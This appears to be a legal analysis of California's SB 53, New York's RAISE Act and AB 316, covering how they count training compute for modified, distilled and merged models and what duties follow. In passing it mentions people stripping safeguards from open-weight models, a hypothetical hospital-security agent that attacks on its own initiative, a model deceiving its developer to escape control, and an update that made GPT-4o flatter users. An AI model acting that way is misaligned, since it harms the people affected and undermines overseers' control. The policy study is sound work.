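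The change between July and September supports the same reading. In July, anyone with enough revenue who had trained a model above the threshold was a large developer. In September, the drafters kept the running total for the model and added a compute test for the person. If inherited compute counts toward that test, "has used" adds almost nothing, because anyone who had finished training a frontier model would pass automatically. The clause would not be entirely redundant, since "intends to use" would still be needed to cover runs that have started but not yet crossed the threshold. The redundancy is therefore a good but not conclusive argument against counting inherited compute.

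The legislature's findings also support the own-compute reading, at least for small modifications. Lawmakers wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They accepted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new laws might then be needed. Wiener told the committee in July that the bill targeted companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, which would not include a company that spends $1.4 million on fine-tuning.

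Small companies would still have lighter duties under the inherited-compute reading, because the heavier ones apply only above $500 million in revenue, but many companies above that threshold are not AI developers. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate of about 9,100 in the United States in 2024, including banks, retailers, manufacturers and hospital systems. If a modifier inherits the base model's compute, any of them could become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model on its own customer emails. The legislature is unlikely to have intended this without saying so.

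Counting only a modifier's own compute is also more practical, because a modifier knows how much compute it has used but may not know how much went into a model it downloaded. Casper and colleagues would leave freely available models out of a developer's total partly because records of how those models were made are often inconsistent. They add that lawmakers might want a special rule for further work on a model that has already passed the threshold, and give SB 1047 as an example. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to favour definitions that let people work out simply and in advance whether the law applies to them, and counting only their own compute does that better.

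The findings are less helpful for the model built in two halves. A model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations is just as advanced when two companies share the work, so a law meant to alert the public to the most advanced systems has good reason to cover it. The inherited-compute reading would close this gap by making the second company a frontier developer, but it would also cover every small fine-tune of a larger model, because the definition offers no way to include one without the other.

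Law firms have mostly not addressed the question. Nelson Mullins' compliance guide, *California SB 53*, advises companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate its cumulative compute. A company that followed this advice would probably include the base model's training, as the inherited-compute reading requires. But the guide does not mention the clause on how much compute the person has used, and a cautious adviser would want the larger figure anyway.

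The other summaries tend to omit key wording. Mayer Brown (2025), Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* all describe a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and omit the separate compute test. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) refers to modifications "applied to the model" but leaves out who applies them. These are short introductions aimed mainly at companies that train their own models, so the omissions are weak evidence for the inherited-compute reading.

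On balance, the own-compute reading is clearly better. It counts everyone's training toward the model's total, but only a person's own training in the test for that person. Its drawbacks are that it leaves the gap between two mid-sized companies and that a large company can easily stay outside the law by licensing or downloading someone else's base model and customising it. *More on SB 53* predicts that this will become the usual practice among large companies and that California will then try to regulate them as well.

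### What the total leaves unsettled

SB 53 lists kinds of training but does not specify how to measure them, so even a lab that trains its own model from beginning to end has to decide which operations to count.

Distillation is the largest omission from the total. Suppose a lab trains a teacher model with 3×10^26 operations, then uses the teacher's answers to train a much smaller student with 1.2×10^25. The student has its own weights and its own original training run, so it is not naturally a modified version of the teacher. Its total is probably 1.2×10^25, far below the 10^26 threshold, even if it performs nearly as well as the teacher. The lab is still a frontier developer because of the teacher, but the student is not a frontier model. If an unrelated company trained the student, that company would not be a frontier developer.

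Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training its teacher, R1. They would count a teacher that the developer trained or paid to use, but not one that anybody could download for free, unless the same developer had recently released it. The Attorney General could try to reach a similar result by arguing that "shall include" allows other inputs to be counted. But that would require treating the teacher's training as computing power used to train the student, which is a very strained reading of the words.

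Synthetic data raises the same issue on a smaller scale. If a model with a trillion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of training text, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Those operations count only if preparing the data is part of "computing for the original training run". Most engineers would treat it as a separate job before the run. Casper and colleagues would include it, because otherwise a developer could move much of its computing into data preparation.

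The attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning have a better claim to be counted. Suppose a lab has trained a model of 500 billion parameters with 8×10^25 operations. It has the model write 20 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, then trains it on the best quarter of them:

generating the attempts: 2 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2×10^25

training on the best quarter: 6 × (5×10^11) × (5×10^12) = 1.5×10^25

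The total is 9.5×10^25 operations if only the training step counts and 1.15×10^26 if generation counts too. Only the higher total makes the model a frontier model. The statute refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, so including generation is the more natural reading, as it was under SB 1047. By the same logic, the lab should also count the operations of any second model that does the scoring.

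A lab could try to keep some compute out of the total by changing what it calls the training. For example, it might have a model attempt millions of mathematics problems, discard the wrong answers, and fine-tune the model on the right ones. Engineers might call this either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on synthetic data. The compute used for the attempts is more likely to count if the lab calls it reinforcement learning, but a sensible regulator would treat both the same because the operations are identical.

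Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same base. The averaging takes almost no compute. If the base took 7×10^25 operations and each copy another 2×10^25, neither copy passes the threshold. The merged model contains the results of both rounds of fine-tuning, so its total should be 1.1×10^26, with the base counted once. But the rule refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and the drafters do not seem to have considered merging. If a hobbyist merges two copies that other people fine-tuned, the own-compute reading would leave the hobbyist outside the law even if the merged model passes the threshold.

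"Material" could refer to the amount of compute a modification uses or to its effect on what the model can do. The word "other" suggests that the drafters considered all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning material, however small. If so, a company cannot leave a round of fine-tuning out of the total because it changed little, or because its only purpose was to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risk, so that a threshold does not discourage it. SB 53 has no such exemption, though safety training usually takes too little compute to push a lab over the threshold unless it is already very close.

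Defining "material" by a change's effect matters less because the law counts only operations. Connecting a model to laboratory equipment may greatly change its abilities, but it adds no training compute, so calling the change material does not raise the total.

Heavy specialisation might take a model outside the law's scope. A frontier model must be a foundation model, which means its developer designed it "for generality of output". A company that retrained a general model so that it could only design proteins could argue that the result no longer qualified, whatever its total training compute. That argument would be weak for the start-up's chemistry model if it could still chat, write code and translate.

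The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the September version removed that power. The Department of Technology must now recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. The department must also aim for tests that outsiders can verify. This will be difficult for reinforcement learning because the lab itself usually holds the records of how many attempts a model generated.

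## What SB 53 requires for modified versions, and what it leaves to liability law

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This can include changes that add little or nothing to a model's training compute, such as a short round of fine-tuning or access to new tools. But the law leaves the largest companies to set their own tests for what counts as substantial, and it requires very little of the original developer once someone else has altered its model. People harmed by an altered copy would have to rely mostly on ordinary negligence law.

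### A new report for a modified version

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the modified version. Under section 22757.12(c) of the text in AGORA, every frontier developer must give basic facts, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

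The law sets no threshold for "substantially modified", in operations or test scores. If the original developer of the trillion-parameter model fine-tuned it on chemistry papers using 6×10^22 operations, that would be only 0.06 percent of the original compute. But if the new version could plan the synthesis of a nerve agent and the old one could not, the company would struggle to call the change minor. A run a hundred times longer that only improved the model's command of Welsh might not count as a substantial modification.

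A start-up that did the same fine-tuning would not have to report, because on the better reading it is not a frontier developer. But the rule is not expressly limited to a company's own models. A large AI company that downloads a rival's frontier model, retrains it heavily and sells the result probably has to publish a report, because it is a frontier developer deploying a modified version of "an existing frontier model".

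The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required report. The penalty clause does not mention other frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must therefore report on its modified versions, but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it does not.

### How the companies draw the line

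A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A court could find that the developer's test missed a substantial modification, even if the developer argues that its test is final. The duty to report does not depend on the developer's opinion, and it also binds smaller frontier developers, which need no framework. The framework's wording will still matter a great deal, because failing to follow a published framework is itself a violation, and usually easier to prove than a missed modification.

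Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest test for when a later version of a model needs another full assessment. The version needs one if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may not be the last one it released. This is sensible, because a series of small improvements could otherwise add up to a large one without triggering an assessment.

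In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta plans a new report for a significant update that uses substantially more compute than the cumulative total for the last version it reported on, or that crosses one of its risk thresholds. It also plans one when other changes, such as new tools, scaffolding or types of input, materially increase a model's abilities in dangerous areas. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had evaluated its Muse Spark model under the updated framework. Meta claimed that its new methods could match its previous model with less than a tenth of the compute, which suggests that a trigger based on compute alone would not be enough.

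Meta's deadline for reports is looser than the law's. Meta promises them "in a timely manner", and it may first try a version on a limited share of users and publish the report at the general release. Under SB 53, making a model available to outsiders counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception would usually cover a trial with a few testers, but it might not cover one with millions of customers.

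OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May for California and the European Union, contains no express test for a substantially modified version under SB 53. Its closest rule applies to models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update its report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks, such as further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. This would be a reasonable test for California too, but OpenAI does not commit to using it there.

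xAI (2025) stated that its December framework complied with SB 53, but gave no test for substantial modification. The June framework from xAI (2026) has none either. It provides that the company "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, in nearly the same words as a passage in OpenAI's document. In both cases the omission is hard to reconcile with the requirement to describe how the company decides.

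Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The announcement outlines the framework's risk categories and capability tiers but does not explain when a model counts as substantially modified. It also proposes a federal law that would have developers update their system cards after substantial modifications, but does not define the term there either.

The table applies the three most detailed policies to four changes. OpenAI's column uses its European rule.

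| Change | Google: new assessment? | Meta: new or updated report? | OpenAI: updated report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning makes the model much better at virology | Yes, if it could undermine the case for accepting the risks | Yes | Yes, if it undermines the case for accepting the risks |
| The company adds powerful tools without further training | Not clearly | Yes, if dangerous abilities materially increase | Yes, if risk materially increases |
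| The model refuses fewer dangerous requests but is no more capable | Probably not | Yes, if the risk assessment materially changes | Yes, if it undermines the case for accepting the risks |
| The company publishes the weights of a hosted model unchanged | Not under this test | Yes | Possibly |

The third row shows a weakness in Google's test. A version with weaker safeguards may be much more dangerous to release, but it does not meet the first condition because its capabilities are the same. Other parts of Google's process might identify the danger. In the fourth row, Meta goes further than SB 53, which does not require a new report when a company publishes the weights of an unmodified model.

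None of these tests defines how large a change must be to count as "material" or "substantial". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks in general have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. A numerical threshold would make a breach easier to prove, but if it were poorly chosen, companies would also know how much they could change without reporting it. Google's approach of checking each version against the last full assessment seems better than a fixed percentage, provided outsiders can see the results.

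### A new version and an update

In August 2026, xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 as its new flagship, a month after the previous one. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that one of the main improvements came from training the previous model for longer. The company claimed that Grok 4.6 beat a leading Anthropic model in some areas. Although the release has a new number, xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* describes it as an update of Grok 4.5. The label makes no difference under SB 53, which requires developers to report on both new frontier models and substantially modified ones.

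In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and the update made the model flatter users excessively. SB 53 was not yet law. Even if it had been, and GPT-4o had been large enough to be covered, OpenAI could have argued that the update did not need a new report. The update changed the model's behaviour a lot but did not make it better at anything likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument would be weaker for a change that made the model help with weapons.

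Many updates have no name. xAI says in its training summary that it continuously refines Grok on new data. Each refinement may be too small to report, so a company that compares each version only with the one before it might never have to publish anything.

### What SB 53 dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 omits both SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and its duty of reasonable care over derivatives. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "very light-touch" and wrote that it did not set specific standards for companies' disclosures. During 2025, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

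Original developers still have to consider what others might do with their models. Deploying a model includes making it available for "modification" or "copying", so publishing the weights is deployment. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's deployment, among other activities, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evades control. That model can be a copy that someone else has modified, because the copy's total training compute is at least as high as the original's.

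SB 53 makes an exception for information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. Google's framework is more lenient, allowing that a release may add little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That may be a fair way to judge the effect of one more release, but if every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' releases to justify its own.

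SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow that description. The developer does not have to keep the risk below a level set by the state. Google's framework allows an open release with less security than Google recommends if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. SB 53 does not forbid such a release as long as the company follows its framework and does not mislead the public about the danger.

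### When a stranger alters an open-weight model

Suppose a large frontier developer publishes its model's weights, and a stranger fine-tunes a copy to help people make chemical weapons. The developer's main duties come before the release. It must follow its framework, review its assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy, and publish a transparency report. No clause in SB 53 expressly requires it to test what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. A framework that ignored this risk would fit badly with the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but the developer could mention the risk briefly and do little about it.

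The original developer does not have to issue a new report for the stranger's version, because it did not deploy that version. The stranger does not have to report anything either, because they used far too little compute to be a frontier developer. If the original developer learns that the altered copy is circulating, it has no duty to warn anyone. But if it continued to advertise the model's safeguards as secure, knowing that people had removed them, it could be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

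The developer's next clear duty arises if someone is hurt. It must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of learning of the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The table shows how these rules apply to stolen or altered weights.

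| Event | Must the original developer report it? |
|---|---|
| Someone posts a version without safeguards, and nobody is hurt | No |
| A thief alters stolen weights, and the altered model causes an injury | Yes |
| An altered open-weight copy contributes to an attack that injures three people | Perhaps, depending on the licence and the type of attack |
| An altered copy gives expert help with a chemical attack that kills 60 people | Almost certainly |

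Even the 24-hour rule does not apply in the first row, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and most of these require harm to have happened already. (The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape control.) The state may therefore learn about a dangerous altered model only after an attack.

The third row depends partly on the word "unauthorized". An unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. An open licence normally permits people to modify the weights, so the stranger's fine-tuning may have been authorised even though the attack was a crime. If the licence forbids removing safeguards, the modification was arguably unauthorised. Oddly, a company that published its weights with no conditions could have less to report than one that tried to prevent misuse.

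The developer could avoid this question after the chemical attack, because harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about is also a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone authorised the modification. The incident only has to pertain to one of the developer's models, and the attack used weights the developer had trained and published. The developer might still argue that the stranger's version was not one of "its" models, but reporting the attack would be safer.

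Failing to report could cost the developer up to $1 million. SB 53 imposes no penalty for the attack itself, even if the release was reckless, unless the developer also violated its framework or another duty in the law. Under SB 1047, the same developer could have faced a fine of up to $14.6 million for a first violation, as well as damages.

### Negligence and AB 316

Section 5(c) of SB 53 preserves duties and remedies under other law, so victims can still sue under California's general rule of "ordinary care or skill", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* summarises. The families of those killed would face the same questions about carelessness, causation and the stranger's crime as they would have in 2024.

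SB 53 may help the families prove their case. A developer's transparency report shows what it claimed to have tested, and its framework shows what it promised to do. If the developer left out sensitive details, it must keep the full version for five years, and a court might order it to hand that version over. A developer that promised to test for hostile fine-tuning and then skipped the tests would be in a weak position. It might be slightly better off if it had never promised anything, although a jury could still find its silence careless.

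The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, was signed two weeks after SB 53. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff alleges caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The text sets no start date, but California bills usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to GovBuddy's *AB 316*, so the law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

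AB 316 covers both original developers and modifiers, with no minimum for compute, cost or revenue. The start-up with the chemistry papers has no duties under SB 53, but AB 316 covers it because it clearly modified AI. AB 316 removes one defence but does not itself make the start-up liable, and a plaintiff still has to establish a valid claim.

Suppose the start-up turns a downloaded model into an agent that checks hospital networks for security flaws. The agent launches a real attack on its own initiative, equipment fails and a patient dies. The family sues the start-up and the model's original developer. AB 316 bars both companies from defending themselves by arguing that the agent made the decision, but it expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer can argue that the start-up removed the safeguards, the start-up can argue that the model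 was already defective when it was downloaded, and a jury can divide the responsibility between them.

The California Legislature's *AB 316*, a later analysis of the bill, records that in September 2025 the Senate clarified which defences and evidence remained available. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a law firm article, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may prove narrower than it looks, because a company that cannot claim the agent acted alone can still claim that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to act that way. This argument will become less persuasive as examples of agents misbehaving accumulate.

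AB 316 would make little difference in the chemical attack case. A stranger chose to commit that crime, so the original developer would blame the stranger rather than the model, a defence that AB 316 still allows.

### Was California right to drop the duties?

The best argument for the change came from critics of SB 1047 in 2024, who said that a duty of care over copies the original developer cannot control might lead companies not to publish weights at all, even for models that would mostly do good. SB 53 avoids this pressure. It also lets companies change their safety methods as the science improves, provided they publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

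Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 after considering the lessons of SB 1047. When it announced its compliance framework, it argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning safety practices as models became more capable or competition increased. This is a benefit, because a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company puts it in its framework. But a company can protect itself by promising less, and it can openly drop a promise if it explains why.

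The case against the change is strongest for the decision to publish weights, which the developer fully controls. SB 1047's ban would have applied at that point, whereas a negligence claim normally comes after people have died. Damages may also be far more than a company can pay, in which case the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a rule about release.

California could have relieved developers of responsibility for what strangers later do with their models without dropping every specific duty about derivatives. For example, SB 53 could have required large frontier developers to fine-tune a model as an attacker would before publishing its weights, and to include the results in the transparency report. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss-120b in 2025, so the work is feasible for a company of that size. A company could still have published a dangerous model under this requirement,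 but it would first have had to find out and disclose what an attacker could turn the model into.

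## New York, 2025 to 2026: from distilled models to California's formula

New York's RAISE Act originally counted a smaller model as a frontier model if a developer used a very large model to train it and it was about as capable as the larger one, however little compute its own training took. California never had such a rule. Neither of the 2025 texts mentioned fine-tuning. In March 2026 the legislature repealed the 2025 text and adopted California's definitions almost word for word, which added fine-tuning to the compute count and removed the rule on distilled models.

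### Distilled models as frontier models

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, introduced the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Assembly, 2025) on 5 March 2025. The bill defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or a model produced by applying knowledge distillation to such a model. It defined distillation as any "supervised learning technique" (training on examples that come with the right answers) that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

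The March text set no minimum cost for the distilled model. A small model that a hobbyist spent $500 training on a frontier model's answers could have counted as a frontier model itself, provided the copy was good enough. In June, the New York State Assembly's amended text limited the class to distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million. At the $2 chip price used earlier, $5 million buys about 3.5×10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the main threshold, so the class still covered models trained with too little compute to meet that threshold.

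The definition had gaps. The teacher had to be a frontier model under the main test, so a model distilled from a student was outside the class. A student as large as its teacher was also outside it. If the teacher only scored the student's attempts, a lab could have argued that this was reinforcement learning rather than supervised learning. It is unclear how a court would have treated a student that matched its teacher in chemistry but was much worse at everything else.

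The start-up that fine-tuned a downloaded model on chemistry papers had not distilled it, because it changed the original's weights rather than training a smaller model. Whether its version was a frontier model depended on whether the operations used to train the original counted toward the new version's total, which SB 1047 had also left unclear. This hardly mattered for the start-up, because New York based a developer's duties on how much the developer had spent.

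### Who was a large developer

The duties applied to a "large developer", a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. In March, the definition also required at least one of those models to have cost more than $5 million. In June, the sponsors moved the $5 million figure to the definition of a distilled model.

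The move changed a large lab's obligations for its cheapest models. Suppose a lab trains a teacher for $150 million and then distils a student for $3 million. The teacher makes the lab a large developer under both texts. Under the March text the student was also a frontier model, so the lab needed a safety protocol before releasing it. The June text no longer counted the student as a frontier model because it cost too little.

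For modifiers, New York's "has spent" is a clearer test than SB 53's "has used". The start-up with the chemistry papers spent about $86,000 on compute and clearly had not spent the original developer's $146 million. A company that put 3×10^25 operations into someone else's frontier model would have spent about $43 million, and would have needed to spend another $57 million on other frontier models to reach the $100 million threshold. A company that only distilled models could eventually have qualified by spending $6 million on each of 17 models, for a total of $102 million.

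A person could also become a large developer without training anything. If the original developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. Publishing the weights under an open licence would not have transferred the duties, because the company keeps its rights when it licenses the model to everyone. Selling the model but keeping the right to run a copy would not have transferred them either.

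A lab might have tried to use this clause to move its duties to a shell company. The March text addressed this by directing courts to disregard the corporate structure if affiliated companies had set it up to avoid liability unreasonably. The sponsors had dropped that provision by June. Both the March and June texts defined a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", which would have given the Attorney General another way to reach the lab.

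### The cost of the "final training run"

The March text defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used "in training a model", but the June text counted only the compute used in "the final training run".

Engineers usually use this phrase for the large run that produces the model, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. The sponsors probably wanted to leave those out. But the new wording made it uncertain whether training done after the large run counted.

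If a lab uses 6×10^25 operations for pre-training and another 6×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2×10^26, which meets the compute test. At the assumed price, each stage costs about $86 million.

| What "the final training run" means | Compute cost | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The large pre-training run | $86 million | No |
| The last run before release | $86 million | No |
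| All the training that produced the released model | $171 million | Yes |

Under the March wording, the cost was clearly $171 million. Under the June wording, the model was a frontier model only on the third reading. That reading best fits the bill's purpose, since a lab could otherwise avoid the law by splitting its training evenly between two stages. But "run" is singular, so a lab would have had a fair argument for one of the other readings.

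The second reading would have especially benefited large companies that modify other developers' models. If a leading lab downloaded a rival's model that had cost $286 million and spent $43 million on a last training run, it could have claimed that the result was not a frontier model, even though the rival's original was.

### When a stranger does the harm

Both 2025 texts addressed "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer had caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime with little or no human involvement.

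Each text had a clause for harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicts, such as someone who alters a model and then uses it in an attack. In March, the harm counted against the developer if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to cause it. The June clause set three conditions, and the developer's conduct had to meet all of them:

1. its activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
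2. the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities;
3. a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Suppose a large developer publishes its model's weights. A stranger downloads a copy, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and follows its advice to make a nerve agent that kills 150 people. The work takes two months, but would have taken two years without the model.

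Under the March clause, the deaths are a critical harm even if the developer could not have foreseen or prevented them, because the release made the attack substantially easier.

The June clause is harder to apply. The model's help was probably a substantial factor. People routinely strip the safeguards from published models, so that step is foreseeable. But very few of them go on to commit mass murder, and if "probable" means more likely than not, the second condition could never be met. A court might have preferred a weaker meaning, such as conduct that a careful developer would expect from at least one user. On the third condition, the developer could have left dangerous material out of the training data or kept the weights private. It might object that a decision not to publish is neither a design nor a security measure, but a protocol for deciding when not to publish is surely a safety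 protocol.

| Variation on the attack | Critical harm in March? | Critical harm in June? |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger could have got equally good help from a textbook | No | No |
| The model saved months of work, as careful tests would have shown | Yes | Probably |
| The model saved months of work in a way no careful developer could have foreseen | Yes | No |
| A thief stole the weights despite excellent security, then altered them | Yes | Probably not |

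The June conditions resemble the questions a jury would ask in an ordinary negligence case. They are fairer to a careful developer than the March clause, which made no allowance for care. But the word "probable" went too far, because the bill was about disasters that are unlikely in any single case.

The clause was part of the definition of critical harm, so it mainly affected which risks a developer had to guard against before release. Neither version made the developer automatically liable for the attack. To obtain a penalty, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer had breached a duty. In March, the maximum penalty for a first violation was 5 percent of the compute cost of all the developer's frontier models, or about $7.3 million for a company whose only frontier model was the trillion-parameter one. The June text replaced this with flat maximums of $10 million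 for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Two smaller changes in June also affected modifiers. The March text, like SB 1047, voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to the people using its products. The June text did not, so an original developer could have tried to make modifiers cover its penalties as a condition of the licence. The sponsors also added a sentence preserving a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

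### Testing for what others might build

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety protocol. Under the June text, the protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by modifying the model, combining it with other software, running it with more computing power or using it "to create another frontier model."

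SB 53 has no instruction as plain as this. A company about to publish its weights could hardly have met this duty without testing altered copies, for example by fine-tuning one as an attacker would. The last part of the duty also mattered for hosted models, because a model can be distilled without access to its weights.

In March the equivalent duty had referred to creating another "foundation model", a term the bill did not define but which would naturally include cheap student models. After the change to "frontier model" and the addition of the $5 million minimum, a developer no longer had to test specifically for the creation of a $3 million student, though it might still have had to consider one as a form of misuse.

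Both texts prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deploying included making the model available for others to modify or copy. Publishing the weights would therefore have been unlawful if tests had shown that altered copies would create such a risk.

### The governor's rewrite

In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025), the bill's Senate sponsor, compared its safety plans to the seatbelts and airbags that parents expect in a car. The comparison fits the company that builds a model better than it fits open weights, which others can modify after release. Bores told WRVO (2025), a public radio station, that AI policy should in many ways be federal, but that Congress had done nothing and states could experiment in the meantime.

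In a memorandum accompanying her signature in December, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she had opened negotiations by proposing a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, and legislators then bargained for additions. Hochul presented the result as "a unified benchmark among the country’s leading tech states", in a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

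The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) postponed the start to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign this amendment until 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 2025 text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by the printed dates was about a week before she signed the amendment. On a literal reading, New York's rule on distilled models may therefore have been in force for a few days.

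The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, including the combined total of compute from original and later training. The table shows how the rewrite changed the provisions that affect modified models.

| Provision | June 2025 text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not mentioned | Count toward the total |
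| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No separate class |
| Minimum compute cost for other models | $100 million | None |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Testing for dangerous modification | Explicit duty | No explicit duty |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Harm by an intervening person | Three conditions | No clause |
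| Sale of all rights in a model | Buyer takes on the duties | No such rule |

Hochul's complaint about specificity was fair in one respect. The 2025 texts did not state whether later training counted, and the phrase "final training run" made this less clear. The rewrite fixed this by adopting California's running total, which includes later training. But it also removed the June text's most specific instruction about modified models, the duty to test for them. Instead, each large company decides for itself when a model is "substantially modified", a phrase neither state defines.

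In their announcement on the New York State Senate site, the sponsors emphasised three provisions legislators had won that go beyond California's law: a dedicated office that developers pay for, incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. These additions are useful, but none specifically addresses modified models. If someone else alters a copy of an open-weight model and that copy kills people, the original developer may have to report the incident sooner in New York, but the developer's duties before publishing the weights are much the same in both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

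The final Act keeps the sentence about blaming someone else. That sentence has less effect than before, because the Attorney General now seeks penalties for missing documents, missing reports, misleading statements and broken promises, not for the harm itself.

### Where New York's copy differs

The compute definitions match, but New York's law, unlike SB 53, also defines "person", and the definition includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Suppose two companies agree that one will train a model with 5×10^25 operations and the other will add 7×10^25. In California, on the better reading of the law, neither has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. In New York, the two could count as one person that used 1.2×10^26 operations. A company that downloads a stranger's model and continues the training alone would still count as a separate person.

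New York did not copy SB 53's instruction to focus on developers "who are themselves at the frontier", or its finding about sparing smaller companies. This makes the argument that a developer who modifies a model counts only its own compute somewhat weaker in New York. But a court there would have good reason to follow California, because New York rewrote its act to match California's.

Under the final Act, buying every right in a frontier model also does not make a company a frontier developer, because the company has not trained the model. The seller remains one because it "has trained" such a model. A large frontier developer that sells a model must renew the disclosure statement it files with the state, but no clause passes its other duties to the buyer.

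### A $6 million distilled model under each version

Suppose a student model cost $6 million in compute and performs nearly as well as its teacher, a frontier model. At $2 per chip-hour:

$6 million ÷ $2 = 3 million chip-hours

3 million × (1.4×10^18) = 4.2×10^24 operations

| | March 2025 | June 2025 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the student a frontier model? | Yes | Yes, if the final run cost over $5 million | No |
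| Duties if the teacher's developer made it | Full | Full, on the same condition | None for the student |
| Duties if an unrelated start-up made it | None | None | None |

The condition in the June column could have decided whether the student was a frontier model. If $2 million of the budget went to generating the teacher's answers and $4 million to training the student on them, the final training run arguably cost only $4 million, in which case the student was not a frontier model.

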